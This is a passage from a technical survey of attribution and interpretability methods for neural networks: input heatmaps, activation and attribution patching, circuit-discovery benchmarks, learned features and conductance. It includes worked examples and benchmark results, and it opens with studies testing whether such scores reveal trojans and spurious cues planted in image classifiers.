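Other researchers have planted a fault in a network and checked whether the scores reveal it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans, which are deliberately planted faults that make a network produce a wrong output when it sees a particular trigger. For each patch trojan, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and trained the network to give those images a wrong label. One trojan made the network label images with a smiley emoji as bullfrogs 96% of the time.

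Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on two such networks, using 100 images that contained a trigger, and measured how well the scores correlated with the trigger's true location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, the plain gradient and sampled Shapley values, were modestly better on average. They report no advantage for the remaining ten, which include integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation.

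The measure is strict, since a heatmap that marked only the middle of the emoji would lose points but could still alert a user. In other respects the test was easy. Networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, and a compact patch suits occlusion, which has trouble with very small or very large features and with sets of features. Most importantly, every test image contained the trigger. A developer searching for an unknown trojan may have no such image, and then no input attribution method can find it. Methods that construct inputs from scratch don't need one, but even with the best of the nine that Casper and colleagues tested, people picked the right trigger out of eight options no more than half the time.

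Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cues in the training data that the user doesn't know about. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one category. To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images from other categories and measured how often the prediction switched. It switched more than 85% of the time for the models they classed as relying on the cue and less than 10% of the time for the normal ones.

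The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. The numbers measure visual similarity. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of a model that uses the tag, and the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
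| Heatmap of a model that ignores the tag, and the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Heatmaps of the two models on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but they also highlight it to a fair degree when the model ignores it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag's location better for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71).

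Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last comparison that the methods don't reveal a cue the user doesn't know about. The numbers support this only indirectly. A similarity of 0.37 is weak, so for three of the four methods the two models' heatmaps do differ. But a user who has only one model can't make this comparison, and the difference can't point to a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

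All the methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew what to look for. This is unsurprising because a heatmap shows which parts of the image support the output, and blur is a property of a region rather than an object in it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). For a model that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The median was also 3 among people who saw the heatmaps and had been warned about possible cues. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had both the warning and a different tool, TCAV, which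 measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

### When to query the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then, where possible, answering it by running the model. To find out whether a raise from 40 to 45 would help the applicant, the lender can enter 45 and read the output. This gives an exact answer with one extra run, far fewer than SHAP needs.

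Ruling out an effect over a whole range of values takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyze a test that tries n random values of a feature within a distance δ of its actual value and looks for a change in the output. If the output never changes faster than L times the input, the test detects an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and it never raises a false alarm. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the probability is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs are enough for 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. But this is the price of checking every combination of small changes. Someone who already suspects the watermark can remove it from a few images and compare the outputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source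 tag.

Input scores are most useful for finding cues that nobody suspected a model of using. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and nobody can think of every edit worth trying, but a heatmap takes little computation and may draw attention to an unexpected cue, such as a tag in the corner. Scores are much less useful for showing that a model doesn't rely on a cue, because a feature with a low score can still have an effect, and a cue that is missing from the user's images gets no score at all. They are also poor at predicting the effect of a moderate change to the input, unless that is the change the method is defined to measure. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, and occlusion correctly describes the effect of replacing a part with its baseline value, because it runs the model on the edited input.

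Scores and queries on a single model cannot show which features matter in the data, because equally accurate models may rely on either of two strongly correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining it with a different random seed can change which of the two SHAP ranks first, although each ranking may be correct for its own model. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more trained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

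## How are neurons, heads, learned features and edges scored?

Most methods for scoring inputs have a counterpart for components. Zhang and colleagues put activation swapping in the same class as occlusion, and attribution patching in the same class as the plain gradient. They also list a Shapley value for neurons and a method called COAR, which resembles LIME and fits a linear model to the effects of removing components.

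A tiny network from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, shows where the main methods differ. It has one input x and computes

y = 2x, then z = min(y, 1)

where y is a unit inside the network and z is the output. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0, so y goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1. The output stops rising once y reaches 1, so the network is saturated at the input. (The paper prints max instead of min, but it describes an output that levels off at 1, which requires min.) Since x affects the output only through y, one would expect y to score 1.

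### A component's own addition to the output

Direct logit attribution uses the fact that a transformer's final residual stream is a sum of the token embeddings and everything the modules have added. To compute a token's logit, the model divides the final stream by a scale factor and takes the dot product with a fixed vector for that token, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into one term per component:

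direct score of component c for token t = (output of c · vector of t) / scale

Suppose a head adds (2, 1) to the stream, the vector for "ley" is (3, −1) and the scale factor is 2. The head's direct score is (2 × 3 − 1 × 1) / 2 = 2.5. A single run of the model gives the scores of all components. These scores, the term for the token embedding and any constants add up to the logit.

The scores cover only what a component itself adds at the position where the model makes its prediction. On the Dursley prompt, that position is the final "Durs". Barez and colleagues explain that the induction circuit needs two kinds of heads. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, which marks "ley" as the token that came after "Durs". An induction head later uses this mark to find "ley" and raises its logit. The induction head gets a high direct score. The earlier head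 gets none for the mark, even though the induction head needs it to find "ley", because the mark is at a different position.

In the tiny network, y adds nothing to the output directly. Its direct score is 0, and z gets all the credit.

### Removing and swapping activations

Ablation also counts what a component does through later components. The researcher replaces the component's activation with an uninformative value r, lets the rest of the network run as usual and measures the change:

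ablation score of c = f(x) − f(x with the activation of c set to r)

The choice of replacement value r matters as much as the choice of baseline does for inputs. Setting y to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so y scores 1. Replacing y with its average over some reference set, say 1.5, leaves the output at min(1.5, 1) = 1, so y scores 0.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that ablation is imprecise because it removes all the information in an activation at once. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", one activation may hold information about the language of the prompt, the landmark and the kind of statement. If ablating that activation causes a large drop in performance, the researcher can't tell which piece of information the model needed.

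Activation patching is more selective. This is the swap from the Dursley example, with h′ as the component's stored activation from a second prompt:

patching score of c = M(x) − M(x with the activation of c set to h′)

M is a number computed from the output, often the difference between two logits, such as those of "Rome" and "Paris". If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", the two runs differ only in the landmark. A component that handles the landmark can then get a large score, while one that only represents that the answer should be a place gets a score near zero. If the second prompt is instead the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching finds components that handle the language. A patching score always depends on the difference between the two prompts. In the tiny network, patching y with its value from the baseline run gives a score of 1 − 0 = 1.

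The direction of the swap matters too. In noising, the researcher inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt and checks whether the behavior breaks. In denoising, they insert a clean activation into a corrupted run and check whether the behavior returns. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two methods using a component C that depends on components A and B.

| How C depends on A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
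|---|---|---|
| C needs both | breaks the behavior | has no effect |
| C needs either one | has no effect | restores the behavior |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss both A and B.

Denoising also credits late components for computation done earlier. In a hypothetical circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to recover the "Prize" logit, because that activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head's output has no effect on the logit if "Peace" is still corrupted.

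Real models contain either-one arrangements because some heads act as backups, doing little in a normal run but taking over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit in the normal run, and the backups replace 2.1 of that when the head is ablated. Direct logit attribution scores the head at 3, but ablation scores it at 0.9 because the logit falls by only that much.

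*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and corruption method can change the results. It recommends corrupting a prompt by swapping tokens, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave abnormally.

### Estimating the swaps with gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once by assuming that the output changes at a constant rate as an activation moves from one value to the other:

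attribution patching score of c = (h − h′) · ∂M/∂h

Here h is the component's activation on the original prompt, h′ is its activation on the other prompt, and ∂M/∂h is the gradient of M at h. When the activation is a vector, the dot product sums the contributions of its entries. This is gradient × input applied to internal activations, with the other prompt as the baseline. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025), however many components there are.

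The method fails in the tiny network. At x = 1 the output no longer responds to y, so the gradient is 0 and the score is (2 − 0) × 0 = 0. Taking the gradient at the baseline instead gives a slope of 1 and a score of 2, which is twice the actual change in the output.

Integrated gradients avoids both errors by averaging the slope along the path from baseline to input. A component's activation, unlike an input, can be moved in more than one way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such ways. IG-inputs moves the network's input from x′ to x, records the gradient with respect to y at each point, and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in y. IG-activations keeps the input fixed and moves y itself. In the tiny network, the slope is 1 over half of either path and 0 over the rest, so both methods give 2 × 1/2 = 1.

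They agree because y rises steadily with x. If the first step were y = 2x² instead, y would still end at 2, and patching it to 0 would still change the output by 1. IG-activations would again give 1. Under IG-inputs, y would not reach 1 until x was about 0.71, so the average slope would be 0.71 and the score 1.41, which is more than the total change in the output. Arora and colleagues attribute this error to IG-inputs averaging the gradients before multiplying, even though y may move farther on some steps than on others. Conductance, an older method from Dhamdhere and colleagues, weights each gradient by how far y moves on that step and gives 1.

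IG-inputs is nevertheless popular, partly because it takes less computation. With five steps it needs about five forward passes, while IG-activations needs about five for each layer, or about 160 in a 32-layer model.

RelP, the method Arora and colleagues prefer, needs only one backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant chosen to give the same result on the current input. In the tiny network, a rule of this kind would turn min(2, 1) = 1 into multiplication by 1/2, and y would score 2 × 1/2 = 1. In a language model, the constants include the attention weights and the scale factors. Where an MLP multiplies two signals, each receives half of the gradient. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation and are applied here to components. Their drawback, shared with the version with constant attention weights, is that they give a component no credit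 for directing a head's attention.

| Method | Calculation for y | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | y adds nothing to the output directly | 0 |
| Ablation to zero, or patching from the baseline run | 1 − min(0, 1) | 1 |
| Attribution patching | (2 − 0) × 0 | 0 |
| IG-inputs or IG-activations | (2 − 0) × 1/2 | 1 |

### From components to edges

A component's score doesn't show which later components used its activation. Suppose patching component A changes a later component, C. A may affect C only through a third component, B, or it may affect C directly while B also receives A's output and amplifies or dampens the signal. Patching A gives the same kind of result in both cases.

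Path patching separates direct effects between components from indirect ones. The researcher gives the swapped activation to one receiving component and the original activation to all the others. If a swap on the edge from A to C changes C, then A is directly connected to C.

A model has far more edges than components. A model with twelve layers, each with twelve heads and an MLP, has 156 components. If the token embeddings and every component can send information to every later component and to the output, the model has 11,611 edges. ACDC, an automated form of path patching, starts at the output and works backward, deleting each edge whose effect falls below a threshold. It needs a separate run for every edge it tests.

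Edge attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient. For an edge from u to v, the score is

edge score = (output of u on the original prompt − output of u on the other prompt) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

The formula works because v reads from the residual stream, where a change in u's output changes v's input by the same amount. For an edge from u directly to the output logit, the score is the difference between u's direct logit scores on the two prompts, if the scale factor stays fixed. In the tiny network, the edge from y to z scores 0, as y does under attribution patching.

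To get a circuit, the researcher ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. This is impossible if the researcher measures the effect of a swap by KL divergence, a common metric for the distance between the model's original output probabilities and those after the swap. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that this distance is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Every gradient is therefore zero at that point, and so is every edge score.

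### Learned features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units, and a high score on one doesn't say which property it was processing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply smaller units. An SAE is a small network that learns to reproduce an activation vector h through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit is a learned feature with an activation aᵢ and a direction dᵢ, so that

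h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant + error

The error is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Because the right-hand side adds up exactly to h, researchers can treat each learned feature as a component. They can ablate a feature by removing aᵢdᵢ from the sum, or estimate the effect of ablating it by multiplying the change in aᵢ by the gradient with respect to aᵢ. They can also score the error as a separate component.

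An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Like an SAE, it uses a wide layer with few active units. In a cross-layer transcoder, each learned feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Researchers use these features to build an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the method of Ameisen and colleagues (2025), which starts with a replacement model: the original model with a cross-layer transcoder in place of its MLPs. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the learned features active at each token position, the output logits and a set of error nodes. An edge from source feature s to target feature t has the weight

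A(s → t) = Σ over layers ℓ of aₛ · [ rₜ · (Jℓ wₛℓ) ]

Here aₛ is the source's activation, wₛℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and rₜ is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix Jℓ describes how the residual stream and the attention heads carry a signal from the source's position to the target's. If a source with activation 3 writes at two layers, and the terms in square brackets are 0.5 and 0.2, the edge weight is 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.1.

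To give the edge weights this simple form, the method holds the attention weights and scale factors at their values on the prompt. It also blocks signals that would pass through other features, so each edge covers only direct influence. A target's input is then the sum of its sources' contributions, apart from constants. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain where the heads attend, a limitation shared with RelP.

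Error nodes represent the difference between the original MLP outputs and those of the transcoder. If a transcoder replaced the min step of the tiny network and output 0.9 where the true value is 1, the error node would supply the missing 0.1. With these corrections, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on the prompt being studied, but a different prompt produces different errors and needs its own corrections. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them. An edge with a large weight from an error node means that an unexplained part of the computation mattered.

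### How well do the scores recover circuits?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare these methods on the same tasks. For each method they keep the top-scoring edges, replace the activations on all other edges with those from a different prompt, and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains:

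faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is a logit difference, and "nothing" means that every edge carries the replaced activations. If m is 4 for the full model, 2.5 for the circuit and −2 for "nothing", faithfulness is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A faithfulness of 1 means that the logit difference in favor of the correct answer is as large for the circuit as for the full model, though more than one circuit may achieve this.

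They repeat the test for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve of results and the line at 1, so lower is better. Small circuits have little effect on the distance. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% on would still get a distance of about 0.03.

The table gives some of the results. In the names task, the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that an edge in that circuit outranks one outside it, so higher is better.

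| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| The same with IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
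| The same with IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients helps a lot on the names task in Qwen, but not everywhere. On the science questions, IG-activations does much worse than the plain gradient. Mueller and colleagues conclude that IG-inputs is best on average. Whole components do poorly largely because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards circuit size when the component is included.

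Exact edge patching measures each edge's effect without approximation, but surprisingly it still does badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. For instance, if a component works with either of two edges, removing just one has no effect, so both score 0 and a circuit built from the top scores may leave out both. But a method that learns which edges to keep by considering many at once was not the best either, and its distance on the multiple-choice task was 0.20.

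The benchmark's second measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, is higher when a method finds components that support the correct answer, and it can exceed 1. In later tests reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), edge attribution patching with IG-inputs scored 3.20 on the names task in Gemma 2 2B. Such circuits produce a stronger preference for the correct answer than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against it. They help identify what supports an answer, but they overstate how strongly the full model favors it.

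Arad and colleagues invited other teams to improve on these results. One team averaged the scores of several methods, which cut the distance on the multiple-choice task to 0.04 for Qwen. Another recomputed the scores on resampled data, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and made other changes to how it selected edges. This matched or slightly improved on the earlier methods in most tests, but on multiple choice in Llama the distance was 0.45, against 0.14 for IG-inputs. Scores from a few prompts may be unreliable, since the same edge may appear to help on one sample and hurt on another.

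Learned features did not do better than individual entries of the activation vector in the benchmark's other track, where the task is to find where a model stores a given quantity, such as the position of the correct answer among four choices. Mueller and colleagues swap the selected features with those from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as it should. On the easy science questions in Llama, this worked 55% of the time with SAE features and 69% with individual entries, averaged over layers. Directions trained for this task reached 74%.

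Arora and colleagues also question whether circuits need learned features. They argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to score an MLP's outputs as its "neurons", because the final weight matrix has already mixed the hidden neurons' activations by that point. Scoring the hidden neurons instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller at similar accuracy.

The test used sentences whose verb must agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have" or "has". The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were scored on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and the circuits were checked on 40 further pairs. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when scored with integrated gradients, but not when scored with RelP. Keeping about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct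 verb, and replacing just those neurons with their averages removed almost all of it. The test leaves the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

The evidence for RelP is weaker on the benchmark, which scores connections between whole heads and MLPs. RelP's average distance over five Llama tasks is 0.08, the same as for ordinary edge attribution patching, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method there. IG-inputs averages 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16. Correcting for saturation brought no overall gain, at least on these tasks.

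Edges between individual neurons are harder to reduce to a short list. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 top-scoring neurons and used RelP to rank the edges among them. RelP did better than IG-inputs, but preserving over 80% of the model's preference still required about 100,000 edges.

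## How are input scores and component scores related?

Some methods give both kinds of score in a single calculation. Integrated gradients is the clearest example. The changes in output that it credits to an input have to pass through the neurons of a hidden layer, so one can divide each input's credit among those neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues defined a neuron's conductance as the credit that flows through it.

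### From one formula to a table

Take a hidden layer with neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, and suppose the inputs can affect the output only through this layer. The chain rule of calculus splits the slope of the output into one term per neuron:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Each term is the effect of input i on neuron j, times the effect of neuron j on the output. Putting these terms into the formula for integrated gradients gives a number for every pair of an input and a neuron:

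Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

with both slopes evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, spell out how the numbers add up. If the inputs are the rows of a table and the neurons are its columns, each row adds up to the integrated gradients score of that input, and each column adds up to the conductance of that neuron. The whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′).

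Completeness therefore holds separately for each layer. In a network with ten layers, the conductances within each layer add up to the full change in output, so adding them across all the layers would count that change ten times. If a connection skips the layer, as in a transformer's residual stream, it needs a column of its own.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that one can get the column sums without filling in the table. When the input moves along the line, neuron j changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ, so

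conductance of neuron j = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂yⱼ) · (dyⱼ/dα) dα

This is integrated gradients with the hidden layer treated as the input, except that the path is no longer straight, because the earlier layers determine how the activations change. Unlike an input, a neuron can therefore have a nonzero score even if it ends at its baseline value. This happens if its activation rises and falls back, and the output is more sensitive to it during the rise than during the fall.

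Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals", but note that recent benchmarks of gradient-based methods don't include it.

### Two networks that compute a minimum

Integrated gradients gave scores of 1 and 0 for min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). At least two small networks compute this function:

Network A: x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

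Network B: x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

In the bicycle example, network A starts with the number of frames and subtracts the frames without wheels. Network B starts with the number of pairs of wheels and subtracts the pairs without a frame. Each network has one hidden unit and a direct path that carries one input to the output.

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ = α and x₂ = 3α. In network A, x₁ − x₂ is negative all along the line, so the hidden unit stays at 0 and gets no credit. The direct path carries x₁, which gets a score of 1. In network B, the direct path carries x₂, which gets a score of 3. The hidden unit is active, with slopes of −1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and its value is subtracted from the output. The hidden unit's entries are therefore 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) × 1 = −3 for x₂.

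| | A: direct path | A: hidden unit | A: sum | B: direct path | B: hidden unit | B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | **0** | 3 | −3 | **0** |
| Sum | **1** | **0** | **1** | **3** | **−2** | **1** |

The input scores are 1 and 0 in both networks. x₂ scores 0 in A because it has no effect on either part of the network along this line, and 0 in B because it adds 3 by one route and subtracts 3 by the other. The component scores distinguish the networks, since they are 1 and 0 in A but 3 and −2 in B.

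Component scores at a single input don't fully describe either network's procedure. At the input (3, 1) the two networks' component scores swap, so that A gets 3 and −2 and B gets 1 and 0. Someone who scored network A only at (1, 3), where its hidden unit gets 0, might conclude that the unit does nothing, but A needs it to compute a minimum.

Shrikumar and colleagues write that their version of conductance inherits implementation invariance from integrated gradients. The two networks show that neuron scores can differ even between networks that compute the same function. The claim is true in the narrower sense that a layer's neurons get the same scores in two networks if the layer has the same activations for every input and the output depends on it in the same way, however the rest of each network is built.

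### What the sums leave out

Even the row and column sums together don't determine the table. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ with two hidden units, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). One unit could compute x₁ and the other x₂, or each could compute (x₁ + x₂)/2.

| | Separate: unit 1 | Separate: unit 2 | Shared: unit 1 | Shared: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
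| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every input and every unit scores 1 in both networks. Someone who wanted to remove the influence of x₁ could switch off unit 1 in the first network, but in the second this would remove half of each input's contribution.

A table with m inputs and n neurons has m × n entries, but its row and column sums provide only m + n − 1 independent numbers, and this gap grows quickly with the size of the table. For a 224 by 224 pixel image and a layer of 1,000 neurons, the table has about 50 million entries and about 51,000 sums.

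### Experiments with conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the column sums on an image classifier with 5,484 filters. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image, and its conductance is the sum over the group. They took 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and removed the filters with the highest conductance until the classifier changed its answer. On average this took 3.7 filters. Only three images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead removed the top ten filters according to an older score, internal influence, the answer changed for only five of the 100 images. (Internal influence averages the gradient along the path but doesn't multiply it by the change in the neuron's activation.)

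Removing a handful of filters with high conductance is usually enough to change a prediction. This doesn't show that those filters are the whole mechanism, because a prediction can also flip easily when the second choice scored almost as high as the first, as it may for two similar breeds of dog.

They also compared conductance with three simpler scores in two other tests. In one, they removed each method's ten top-scoring filters one at a time and correlated the scores with the drop in the output. In the other, they chose the filters that scored highest for a set of five categories and trained a simple classifier to tell the categories apart using only those filters. The accuracies are averages over four such sets of categories, and random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

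| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 69% | 88% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 57% | 84% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 49% | 73% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 47% | 60% |

Gradient × activation predicts the effect of removing a single filter better than conductance does. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as partly an artifact, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance does best in the second test, but that test measures how useful a filter is for recognizing a class in general. A filter can be useful for recognizing cheeseburgers without having contributed much to the output for a particular image of one.

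Shrikumar and colleagues also compared these methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons whose activations were farthest from baseline, and checked whether those neurons' scores added up to the change in output. Conductance did no better than the gradient times the change in activation. DeepLIFT, applied to hidden neurons, had an error 8% lower than conductance in one layer and 43% lower in the next, and took 15 seconds compared with 564 for conductance. Conductance's better theoretical basis has therefore not given it a clear advantage in predicting the effect of removing neurons.

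The more distinctive use of conductance is to examine the table's individual entries rather than its sums. To find out whether a classifier of film reviews had filters for negation, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for filters with high conductance on "this is not good" whose credit came from the words "not good". They found three. They then ran the network on about 4,000 other sentences. The ones on which these filters had high conductance mostly contained negations or qualifications, with a few errors. Neither set of sums could have identified these filters, because word scores and filter scores don't show which filters responded to which words.

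In an image of two traffic lights, Lundstrom and colleagues found that the heatmap was concentrated on the one on the right. They summed the table over the region containing that light, to rank the neurons of one layer by the credit that flowed through them from that region alone. When they switched off the top 1%, the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.98 to more than 0.99, and the heatmap moved to the light on the left. When they instead switched off the top 1% by ordinary conductance, confidence fell to 0.94 and the heatmap scattered. The regional ranking seems to have found neurons that carried evidence from the right-hand light, and the network could do without them because it could still use the left-hand one.

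### Why a list of input scores is too short

The loss of information in the row sums has a counterpart that concerns input scores alone. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no list of input scores can meet two natural requirements for every piecewise-linear function. The input space of a ReLU network divides into regions, and within each region the network is linear: f(x) = w·x + b, with a fixed list of slopes w and a fixed constant b. The requirements are:

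- **Weak dependence:** the scores are the same for all inputs in a region, and depend only on that region's w and b.
- **Completeness, in a broad sense:** someone who knows the scores and the input can work out the output by a fixed rule, which may or may not be addition.

The proof counts numbers. With D inputs, a region has D slopes and one constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, but there are only D scores. So there must be two different linear functions on the region that get the same scores. By completeness, the rule then returns the same output for both functions at every input in the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same slopes and the same constant, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. (Strictly, the counting step also requires the scores to vary continuously with w and b. Otherwise one could pack two numbers into the digits of one.)

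A baseline generally doesn't help, except in networks without biases or when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this for integrated gradients with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. They use (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
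| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the output rises three times as fast with x₁ as with x₂. Yet integrated gradients scores x₂ higher at the first input, both equally at the second, and x₁ higher at the third. Because the method is complete, its scores must also reflect the stretch near the baseline where x₂ mattered more. The plain gradient gives the local slopes, 3 and 1, at all three inputs, but one can't recover the output from them without knowing the constant.

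Their solution is to give credit to the biases as well. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its inputs doubles its output, and for such functions gradient × input adds up exactly to the output. A network with biases is the same thing with some extra inputs that always equal 1. The full list of scores, which they call the full-gradient, meets both requirements because it is longer.

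For the saturated network at x = 2, the full-gradient attributes the whole output to the constant, as the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation does. It requires no baseline, but it gives x a score of 0, which doesn't help a user who wants to know how much increasing x from 0 to 2 contributed to the output.

The full-gradient combines input scores with a kind of component score, but this is not always enough to tell two algorithms apart. Networks A and B have no biases, so their full-gradients contain only the input terms, which are 1 and 0 in both networks.

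### Keeping patches and heads together

Some architectures make it easy to keep the whole table. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) do this for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors and is trained to make the vectors of an image and its caption similar. The version they study cuts the image into patches and processes them with a transformer. An extra token collects information from the patches, and its final state becomes the vector for the image.

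Like the final residual stream of a language model, this vector is a sum. The attention part of the sum has one term for each combination of a patch i, a layer l and a head h:

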